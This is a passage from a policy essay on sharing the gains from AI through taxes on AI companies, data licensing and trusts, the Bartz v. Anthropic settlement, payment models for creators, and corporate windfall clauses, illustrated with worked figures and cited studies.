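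In principle, Vincent's tax avoids these problems by targeting rent. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets among the things a government can tax without reducing output, because nobody can make more of them. This reasoning applies better to a private archive than to the open web, which every developer can copy.

Rent is hard to identify. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion, nine fail and the tenth earns $100 billion. The tenth seems to have made $90 billion in rent, but the investors as a group have only got their money back. If they had expected the government to take half of the $90 billion, they would not have invested. One solution is a tax that lets companies deduct all their investment immediately but not their interest, and that treats losses the same way as gains. The government would then have to send money to companies that fail, which voters may not like.

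Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that because capital can move abroad, a country that raises its capital tax on its own collects less revenue and loses more growth than it would if other countries raised theirs too. They add that companies can avoid taxes more easily than they can avoid paying their owners, which is one argument for collecting a tax in company shares.

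### Collecting from a company abroad

Dynan and colleagues wrote about the United States, which has AI companies to tax, but most countries have few or none. Under the usual tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office or a factory. An AI company can serve millions of people in a country without such a presence. It can also assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, so that the profits appear there.

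Suppose an American AI company has worldwide sales of $100 billion and profits of $30 billion. People in a country of 50 million buy $1 billion of its services, all for personal use, and the company has no presence there. The table shows roughly what that country could collect under different taxes.

| Tax | What the country can tax | Revenue | Per-head yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax on profits | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
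| Pillar One, with a 25% national tax rate | $50 million of profit | $12.5 million | $0.25 |
| Digital services tax at 3% | $1 billion of sales | $30 million | $0.60 |
| Token tax or VAT at 10% | $1 billion of sales | $100 million | $2.00 |
| Global minimum tax | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

A digital services tax is a national tax on a technology company's sales to local users. Because it applies to sales, a country can collect it wherever the company reports its profits. The tax is also crude because it ignores profitability. A 3% charge takes a tenth of the profit from a company with a 30% margin and three-fifths from one with a 5% margin, and a company that loses money still has to pay.

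More than a dozen countries have a digital services tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) lists rates from 2% in the United Kingdom to 7.5% in Turkey. The British tax raised about £680 million in the 2023–24 tax year, or about £10 per person. France's 3% tax raised about €750 million in 2024, or about €11 per person. Neither country pays this money out as a dividend.

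Few of these taxes were designed for AI. The British tax covers online marketplaces, social media and search engines, while the Spanish one covers advertising and user data. A chatbot subscription doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so governments would probably have to extend their laws to tax it.

A token tax would need new ways of checking what companies owe. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which run the models, to compare the tokens a company reports with their own logs. If that fails, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices when it taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two methods are still unsolved problems, and that a business running an open model on its own machines would escape all three. They add that tax rates would need to differ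 by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

### Pillar One

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, spent years negotiating Pillar One, a replacement for digital services taxes. It would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals based on where their customers are, even if the companies had no local office. Its main part, Amount A, covered groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where a group made its sales would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that margin.

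The company in the table earns $20 billion in profit above a 10% margin. A quarter of that is $5 billion, and the country's 1% share of the $5 billion is $50 million. If the company's margin were 10% or less, the country would get nothing.

Negotiators drafted a treaty, but the deadline for Amount A passed without agreement in 2024. The OECD said that countries had settled the vast majority of issues, International Tax Review reported in *Amount A deadline passes without agreement*, but the talks then stalled. In April 2026 an OECD official reported more interest in continuing them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says*. The following month the G7 countries set the modest goal of reaching a "shared understanding" of the problems by the end of the year, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks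 by Year-End*. There is no date for a new treaty, though Law360 reported in *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* that by the end of October countries had also asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy.

### American retaliation

The United States considers digital services taxes discriminatory because most of the companies that pay them are American. In 2019 and 2020 it opened cases under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. It announced action against six countries' taxes in June 2021. USTR's official case list, *Section 301*, shows that the government ended most of these cases that November, after agreeing with several of the countries that Pillar One would replace their taxes.

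The dispute returned when Pillar One failed. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that singled out seven countries, according to EY (2025). One of them, Canada, dropped its tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks. In April 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said new Section 301 actions were already in draft (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). On June 26 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals.

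Trump may have trouble carrying out the threat. According to Xinhua, the Supreme Court struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs, which relied on emergency powers, in February 2026, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. The European Union did not back down (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). But the threat could still work, because the exports at risk can be worth far more than the tax revenue. Britain collects hundreds of millions of pounds a year from its tax and sells the United States tens of billions of pounds' worth of goods. A poorer country that depends on one or two exports would face a much bigger risk.

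Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce a token tax together, and note that the EU kept its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Extending VAT to AI services is probably safer because it treats local and foreign sellers alike, although consumers bear most of the cost. American pressure can also reach foreign AI companies. The US government has threatened fees or restrictions on European service firms, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

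### The global minimum tax

The other half of the OECD plan, Pillar Two, is in force in many countries. It sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with revenue above €750 million, in each country where they operate. If a company books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes a top-up tax of roughly $100 million. The low-tax country can collect this tax. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can, and a backup rule lets other countries collect what remains.

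Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened countries that applied the rules to American companies. The compromise, which 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted in January 2026, exempts groups with American parent companies from both the headquarters rule and the backup rule, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Trump has since dropped the threat, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The exemption does not cover a low-tax country's own top-up tax, according to Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side by Side Package*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the result fragmented and flawed but better than abandoning the tax.

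The gains from the minimum tax are going to places where multinationals book their profits. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Ireland has about 5.5 million people, so this is roughly €900 per person next year and €550 a year later on, or 50 to 80 times what France gets per person from its digital services tax. Countries that supplied training data and customers, but where American AI companies book no profits, receive nothing from the minimum tax on those companies.

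## Licensing, data trusts and collective bargaining

A government can tax only where it has the power to collect, but a contract can cross almost any border. A newspaper in Madrid can sell its archive to an AI company in San Francisco and be paid as it would for any other export. To make such a deal, a seller needs data the company can't simply take, and enough of it to be worth a negotiation. Big publishers meet both conditions, but most data contributors meet neither on their own, so licensing proposals usually begin by pooling contributors' rights.

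### Who the existing deals pay

The largest licence with a known price is OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, worth more than $250 million over five years. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, according to Quartz.

Little of the licensing money reaches the people who did the writing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas surveyed deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most left out the original creators, including News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and the researchers who write for the academic publisher Wiley. In the exceptions, either the work was sold in clear units, such as books, or somebody bargained for the creators. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the fee equally with the author, while *Le Monde*'s journalists won 25% of the newspaper's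 AI income through their union.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of 73 deals mention any share for contributors. Fifteen of the other deals had published prices, totaling $677.3 million. Only one of the six sharing deals had a published figure, $2,500. Because 57 of the 73 prices are secret, creators may have received much more than that. The two surveys also cover many of the same deals, so they are not independent evidence. Even with these limits, the evidence suggests that contributors receive little of the money from such deals.

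Leaving a salaried journalist out of the licensing money is a smaller wrong than leaving out a Reddit user, because the journalist has already been paid for the article. But sharing the money more fairly would give each person little. Google's payment to Reddit, split among the site's roughly 100 million daily users, would give each of them 60 cents a year.

### Why one person's data is cheap

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, trace the low price to overlap. They treat each creator's work as a noisy estimate of the best answer to a user's question. Its precision, $k$, stands for quality. The correlation, $\rho$, runs from 0, when creators' errors are unrelated, to nearly 1, when their works are almost interchangeable. A developer that combines $N$ equally good works gets an answer with precision

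$$K = \frac{Nk}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 creators and a correlation of 0.5, $K$ is about $2k$, so the thousand works together are worth about as much as two unrelated ones. The thousandth work adds only $0.000002k$, and a creator who bargains alone can't get more than that. If all thousand refuse together, the developer loses all of that value, so each of them could ask for up to $0.002k$, a thousand times as much.

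Farboodi and colleagues also argue that strong copyright would not fix this. Even if bargaining cost nothing, creators would earn too little to put in the effort, and the developer's product would have half the precision that would be best for society. The figure of one half depends more on the buyer than on the overlap between works. In their model, a single developer buys everything and sets the price. If creators' costs rise with the square of quality, such a buyer stops at half the best level even when no two works overlap. Several developers competing for the same work would pay more. They call parts of their analysis preliminary, but the basic point about creators selling alone is sound.

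One proposal is to create a body that licenses work for many creators, as ASCAP and BMI do for American songwriters. It would set a minimum price, charge developers a large fixed fee for access and a low fee for each additional work, and give a bonus to unusually original creators. The proposal assumes for now that this body knows every creator's costs, which no real body would know.

### How a data trust works

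A data trust adapts an old legal arrangement in which one person looks after property for another. The lawyer Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence set out a version for data in 2019. It would work in four steps:

1. Contributors sign a deed that assigns rights to trustees, such as the copyright in their recordings. Most legal systems don't treat personal data as property, so there the contributors would authorise the trustees to use their rights to see, move or delete it.
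2. The trustees accept a duty of loyalty. They must act in the contributors' interest and may not profit from their position, and contributors can take them to court if they do.
3. The trustees set the terms of use. They decide who may train on the data, for what purpose, for how long and at what price.
4. The trustees collect the income, deduct their costs and divide the rest as the deed lays down, perhaps equally, by hours contributed, or on a common purpose such as language teaching.

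In a data union, members keep their rights and let the union negotiate for them. Its power comes from their willingness to withdraw their data together. Members of a data cooperative own it and elect its board, usually with one vote each, so a majority can adopt a policy that a minority dislikes. In a data trust, the trustee owes loyalty to all the beneficiaries, including any who disagree with the majority. A collecting society is a form of collective licensing. It sells access to its members' whole catalogue on standard terms and pays them according to recorded use. Because it deals only in copyright, it would suit a songwriter but not someone who contributed chatbot conversations or step counts.

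Few data trusts exist, and most of them don't pay the people whose data they manage. Britain's Data Trusts Initiative funded three pilots in 2022, for a fishing town, for patients of family doctors, and for mothers and babies in Scotland. The pilots were meant to give people a say in how others used their data, not to provide an income.

The best-known community collection belongs to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded roughly 310 hours of speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and it lets others use the data only for purposes that benefit Māori people. Keeping control probably cost the speakers little money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that video footage sells to AI developers for $1 to $4 a minute. At those prices, the whole collection would have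 sold for $18,600 to $74,400, or roughly $7 to $30 a speaker. Scarce speech might sell for more, but the price would have to be vastly higher to make a large difference to each speaker.

Karya, a non-profit in India, pays people about $5 an hour to record speech in Indian languages, and pays them again when it resells the recordings. Both payments cover only new data that a customer has asked for.

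Vana, a company that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pools personal data from more than a million users. Quartz reports that a typical payout is a few dollars. Vana's chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, co-wrote the survey of data deals and has a commercial interest in the argument that existing deals neglect creators. That interest makes the small payouts at her own company more persuasive.

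Data trusts and similar bodies have stayed small mainly because revenue of a few dollars per member barely covers the cost of signing people up, verifying their data and paying them, let alone the cost of trustees who are personally liable for mistakes. Developers can also get data more easily from platforms. Reddit's terms of service, for example, let the company license its users' posts, so Google can make one deal with Reddit instead of negotiating with millions of users. A trust can withhold only data that developers don't already have, so someone who joins today cannot take back a decade of public posts.

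### Bargaining together without becoming a cartel

Competition law is an obstacle to pooling. American law ordinarily treats independent sellers who agree on a price as a cartel, even if they are illustrators. ASCAP and BMI operate under court-supervised agreements with the Justice Department that date from 1941. If a radio station and ASCAP can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it. A new group of writers has no such arrangement, and fear of a lawsuit may stop it from forming.

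RadicalxChange, a non-profit that campaigns for people to have a stake in their data, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, an explicit exception that would let rights holders who meet certain conditions form a joint body and bargain with the large AI developers. If the talks stalled, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Congress would not have to set a price or change copyright law.

The precedent for an antitrust exemption covering data is the Capper–Volstead Act of 1922. Small dairy farmers had to sell their milk within days, before it spoiled, while processors could wait, and the act let the farmers market it together. It also let the Secretary of Agriculture intervene if a cooperative raised prices too far, and a safe harbour for data would probably need a similar check. President Trump's National AI Legislative Framework recommends an antitrust exemption for rights holders.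 The Senate Judiciary Committee has more than once approved a similar bill for news publishers, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

Writers who withhold their work from an AI developer have less leverage than dairy farmers who withhold milk from a processor, because the developer still has everything the writers have already published. An antitrust exemption for collective bargaining would be most useful to people whose data is valuable only while it is fresh, such as journalists, and to people who keep their data off the public web. It would do little for authors of old forum posts unless the law also gave them a claim over past copying.

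Anthropic's leaders had discussed the same problem in the company's first year. A 2021 memo that came to light in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", warned that a few large companies were using the labour of many people to train AI, keeping the profits and in the long run making that labour obsolete. It proposed "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age", in which each trained model would be treated as something like a company and data producers would hold equity in proportion to what they supplied. Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, and the practice would become a norm and eventually a legal right.

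RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the plan to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the organisation later wrote that the author is unknown. Notes in the margins show that Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones took the idea seriously. Jones compared data to farming and forestry, where many small producers supply an essential input and market rules keep any one buyer from taking all the value. Amodei thought such an arrangement might eventually emerge, but only after "hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

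RadicalxChange says nobody has built the scheme because a company that pays for data, or gives away part of its models, loses ground to rivals that train on the same material for free. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a company that wanted the scheme could have published it and lobbied for a law binding all its competitors.

### Fair use sets the price

How much a developer will pay for a licence depends on the consequences of training without one. In the United States, those consequences depend on whether training counts as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it does, a licence is worth only what it adds beyond permission to copy, such as clean files, fresh articles or access to paywalled material. If training is infringement, the developer has to compare the price of a licence with damages of up to $150,000 a work.

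American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but that downloading books from pirate sites was not fair use. Another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on very similar facts in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he stressed that the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. Farboodi and colleagues point out that neither side can base its plans on rulings like these.

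RadicalxChange argues that no clean ruling is possible. A general finding of infringement would mean damages in the trillions of dollars for companies the American government regards as vital to national security, while a general finding of fair use would let any new technology ignore the law. These consequences give judges reason to hesitate, but they don't show that judges can't decide. Appeals courts have settled awkward questions with a great deal of money at stake before. For now, the uncertainty helps rights holders, because developers will pay something to be rid of it. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October share prospectus still defends its training as fair use while warning investors about copyright liability.

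### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic settled piracy claims for $1.5 billion, the largest sum any AI company is known to have paid over training data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%.

First payments were due in the week of November 23, at $2,203.56 a book, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. That is about 70% of the award, which should total around $3,150. The rest will follow once Anthropic pays the balance, a payment that its stock market listing brought forward. For most general books still in print, the author and publisher split the award equally by default, so the author can expect roughly $1,575. An author who owns all the rights gets the whole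 amount.

A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries in 2021 or 2022, it had an ISBN or Amazon number, and its owner had registered it on time with the US Copyright Office. Registration had to come within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. These deadlines matter because US law offers fixed damages, which require no proof of actual loss, only for works registered promptly.

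The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) confirms that authors and publishers outside the United States could claim, so Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* is wrong to describe foreign works as excluded by definition. In practice, the registration rule still excluded many of them. American publishers often register their books routinely, while foreign publishers have little reason to. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign owners are less likely to hold American registrations.

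Writer Beware estimates that the settlement covers about 7% of the roughly seven million works in the pirate collections, most of which were foreign or unregistered. That figure somewhat overstates the exclusion, because the collections held many duplicates. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that the settlement's list also left out foreign editions, which often lacked ISBNs or registrations.

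Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who asked the court to widen the list. The judge refused because they had no standing to object on behalf of books outside the settlement, and because the owners of those books keep their right to sue. That right isn't worth much to most of them, because a foreign author who sues in the United States without first registering the copyright can't normally recover fixed damages or legal fees, and proving the actual loss from one pirated copy would cost far more than it brought in.

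Language was another barrier. A Spanish-speaking author in Mexico told the court that she could not understand the notice and that nobody had provided a translation. She wanted to leave the settlement, and the judge excused her for missing the deadline. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, is in English and French.

The Anthropic settlement has made piracy expensive, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025) treats the case as a turning point in how companies must acquire data. But the money settles claims over past copying and licenses no future use, and Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the two pirate collections. A developer can still rely on Judge Alsup's reasoning if it buys one second-hand copy of each book and scans it. At $10 a copy, buying all 482,460 books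 would cost less than $5 million.

### A licence that nobody can refuse

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended a mandatory licence for AI training, rather than leaving the question to the courts. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and rights holders could not refuse. Once a developer earned money from the model, it would owe a percentage of revenue in royalties, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. One central body would collect the royalties and distribute them through organisations of rights holders, including to creators who belonged to none. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, dissented and preferred to let developers train for free unless owners opted out.

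The department took comments into early 2026, and the plan cannot bind anyone unless Parliament amends the Copyright Act. The amount raised would depend mostly on which revenue the royalty covers. A 1% royalty on $1 billion of sales in India would raise $10 million, less than a cent per Indian. On worldwide sales of $100 billion, it would raise $1 billion, or about 69 cents each. But the money would go to copyright holders, mainly those whose work had been catalogued.

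The plan copies the music business, where collecting societies have sent royalties across borders through reciprocal agreements for about a century. A Ghanaian songwriter joins a society in Ghana, which authorises the French society, SACEM, to license her songs in France. When a Paris radio station plays one, SACEM collects the fee, deducts its costs and sends the rest to Ghana. The standard agreement also lets the society that collects the fee keep up to 10% for social and cultural purposes in its own country. If SACEM kept 15% of a €100 fee for costs and then 10% of the remainder, €76.50 would reach Ghana. If the Ghanaian society then kept 15% of that, the songwriter would get about €65.

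The members of CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, collect about €14 billion a year, around nine-tenths of it for music. No treaty divides this money among countries, and governments don't have to approve each payment. But Europe accounts for about half of the total, or roughly €9 per person, while Africa accounts for less than 1%, or under 10 cents per person. These are the amounts collected in each region, not the amounts received there. Royalties for foreign songs are sent abroad, so on balance they tend to flow to big music exporters such as the United States, Britain and Sweden.

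An AI version would have the same bias. Collecting societies can use a radio station's playlist to decide whom to pay, but nobody can list the works behind a chatbot's answer. Sweden's society, Stim, began selling a collective licence for training music models in 2025, so societies can at least sell the permission. For text, a society would have to divide the money by a rough proxy, such as sales or library loans, and people who have never published anything would get nothing.

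### When payment speeds up displacement

Even if contributors overcame all this and secured a regular royalty, it could lose them their customers, a theoretical paper from November 2026 suggests. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform such as Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. The model has two photographers, one better than the other. The platform sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for the AI's, and the photographers then decide whether to stay. A photographer who leaves takes her pictures out of the training data.

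An example shows how this result arises. The platform has 1,000 customers, who each buy at most one picture. The weaker photographer's picture is worth $5 to a customer whose taste it fits exactly, and the stronger photographer's is worth $7. These values fall by up to $10 the further a picture is from a customer's taste. The AI is trained on both photographers' work, and its pictures fit every taste and are worth $6 to everyone. Photographers receive 30% of the sales revenue from their own pictures. If the platform pays for data, they also split 30% of the AI's revenue equally. Staying on the platform costs the weaker photographer $157.50. With these numbers, the paper's formulas give the following results.

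| | Before AI | AI, no pay for data | AI, pay for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $3.00 | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| AI sales | – | 500 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $180.00 | $157.50 | $855.00 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $360.00 | $367.50 | $952.50 |
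| Platform's income | $1,260.00 | $4,225.00 | $4,217.50 |
| Customers' gain above the price paid | $1,000.00 | $725.00 | $12.50 |

If the platform doesn't pay for data, the weaker photographer will leave unless her sales cover her costs. The platform needs her pictures for training, so it keeps photographers' prices low enough for her to go on selling. When it has to pay for data, the royalty alone keeps her on the platform. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of photographers' pictures and steers customers to the AI. The AI's sales nearly double, although it is no better and no cheaper than before. If the AI were worth $1 more to customers, neither photographer would sell anything.

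Both photographers are better off financially, and the weaker one earns more than five times as much, but the customers are worse off. The photographers may also have lost something if they wanted the work rather than the money, but the model doesn't count the work. It also leaves out where new pictures would come from once nobody is buying them.

The result holds up when the AI takes moderate effort to use, and when one photographer's pictures improve it more than the other's. It can fail when the platform pays by contribution, because a photographer whose pictures add little to the AI may earn too little to stay. The model also assumes conditions that don't apply to most data contributors. It has only two creators, and each can withdraw data that the platform can't replace. The platform also sells the creators' work, so it has a reason to keep them in business. The developer of a general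 chatbot doesn't sell forum posts and already holds copies of them. It never had to protect the posters' livelihoods, so paying them could not remove that protection.

The result applies best to stock photography, music services and publishers that build their own AI, where royalties are also most practical. It depends on paying creators only if they stay on the platform. A dividend paid whether or not a creator stayed would not make up for lost sales as a reason to stay, so the platform would still have to keep her pictures selling to retain her.

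## Windfall clauses and other company pledges

Besides paying taxes and licence fees, a company can promise to share its profits. Such a promise can cover people in any country without requiring a treaty, and nobody has to work out how much each person's data contributed. But the company decides whether to promise anything, and it usually writes the terms.

The most detailed proposal is the windfall clause, a company's binding promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out how one might operate in *The Windfall Clause*, which was partly funded by OpenAI. They were worried about a future in which AI does most human work and a few companies' shareholders collect most of the income. They define a windfall as yearly profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the total yearly output of all countries.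 They think profits that large are unlikely but possible, and they say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

### The contract and its brackets

The contract is between a company, called the signatory, and a separate body, called the distributor, that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The company owes nothing when it signs. Each year it adds up its profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and compares the total with gross world product as estimated by a body such as the World Bank. It then pays a percentage of the profit in each bracket, as people do with income tax. The dollar amounts below assume the 2025 gross world product of about $117 trillion.

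| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share owed on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% |

Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative brackets, a company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest. It would pay a total of 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profits.

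In their other example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes $24 billion in the 1% bracket and $464 billion in the 20% bracket, or $488 billion in all. The United Nations expects about 10 billion people in 2060, so an equal split would give each person about $49, or a little over $70 in today's money. The company would keep $4.5 trillion before tax.

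The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has a legal purpose, since a company that has made small payments for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The distributor would also get practice before large sums arrived. Because each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, a company never ends up with less by earning more.

### What the largest companies would owe now

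When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company profitable enough to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product in 2018.

The AI boom has pushed several technology companies' annual profits over the $117 billion threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $160 billion before tax in 2025. The chip designer Nvidia earned about $140 billion in its financial year to January 2026, and Microsoft about $124 billion in its year to June 2025. At 1% of profits above the threshold, Alphabet would owe about $430 million, Nvidia $230 million and Microsoft $70 million. The total of $730 million is 9 cents for each person on Earth. If Nvidia's profits doubled to $280 billion, it would owe $1.6 billion, or about 20 cents per person. Amazon, Meta and the chipmaker TSMC earned less than the threshold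 in 2025 and would owe nothing.

Anthropic is much further from the threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in profit. At that margin, Anthropic would need yearly sales of more than $1 trillion before it owed anything.

Reported profit can also be a poor measure of success. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, but recorded a loss of about $80 billion because its rising value increased the cost of notes that convert into its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues think basing the clause on a company's stock market value is a promising alternative, because managers can't easily push that value down without upsetting shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no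 profit.

### Whether directors may sign

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Delaware courts give directors wide latitude under the business judgment rule and accept that charitable gifts can benefit a company by creating goodwill, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars may be lawful even though it looks like a breach of that duty. The gifts must be reasonable, and the courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a Delaware court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, which one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate gift.

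A windfall payment could be larger than any of these, but proponents of windfall clauses argue that a court should consider the promise's expected cost when the directors made it, as it would with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, but that doesn't make the original grant excessive.

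To estimate the expected cost, they suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the present cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large company.

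The more serious difficulty is that the promise costs more as success becomes more likely. If a company has a 10% chance of owing the same yearly amount starting in ten years, the promise costs it about $200 billion today. Directors of a leading AI company could not easily call that an ordinary act of goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that companies will be less willing to sign once a windfall is a clear prospect, and call the project urgent for that reason.

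The legal argument is easier to make for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic describes itself as one in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public. Chinese company law also requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues stress that they are not experts on it and treat that part of their analysis as preliminary.

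### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave largely open how to distribute the money. They assume it should go worldwide, and ask whether each country or each person should get the same amount, and whether poor countries should get more or be paid sooner. They want the distributor to use the money effectively, account for its decisions and give everyone some say. They also want companies to have a reason to cooperate, perhaps through limited influence over the spending.

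Most of these aims can conflict. A distributor trying to do the most good per dollar might spend everything on malaria and vaccines, which would help many poor people but give most data contributors nothing. An equal dividend would reach every contributor but give the same amount to a Swiss banker and a Malian farmer.

People outside the company would also need a way to enforce the promise. The contract is between the company and the distributor, so a data contributor in Peru could not ordinarily sue if the distributor wasted the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of the decision-makers, or giving individuals the right to challenge decisions in court. Either would take years to arrange across nearly 200 countries.

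### Why rivals might sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) offer a self-interested reason for companies to sign. They add a windfall clause to an existing model of companies racing to build AI that would transform society. Each company decides how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a company down, and the fastest company wins a prize worth 1. The winner's level of care equals the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

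The companies' behaviour depends on their enmity, $e$, which is 0 if a company finds a rival's victory as good as its own and 1 if it finds that as bad as a disaster. If the leader's capability is ahead of the next company's by $\Delta$, the leader chooses a level of care of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the level of care is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster.

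Now suppose the winner has promised to give away a share $\tau$ of the prize. Let $d$ measure how much the companies dislike the causes that receive it, on the same scale. The companies then act as if enmity were

$$e' = e\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If the companies value a dollar given away at 70 cents, $d$ is 0.3. A promise to give away 60% then lowers enmity from 0.5 to about 0.24. That is below the leader's margin of 0.25, so the leader takes full care and the disaster can't happen. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and the loser's from 0.25 to 0.62. Both are better off because removing the even chance of losing the prize is worth more to them than the share they give up.

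The gain is much smaller with the brackets in the original proposal. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them. In the example, that promise lowers the chance of disaster only from 50% to 46% and raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.52. The model is therefore a better argument for a far more generous clause than for the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

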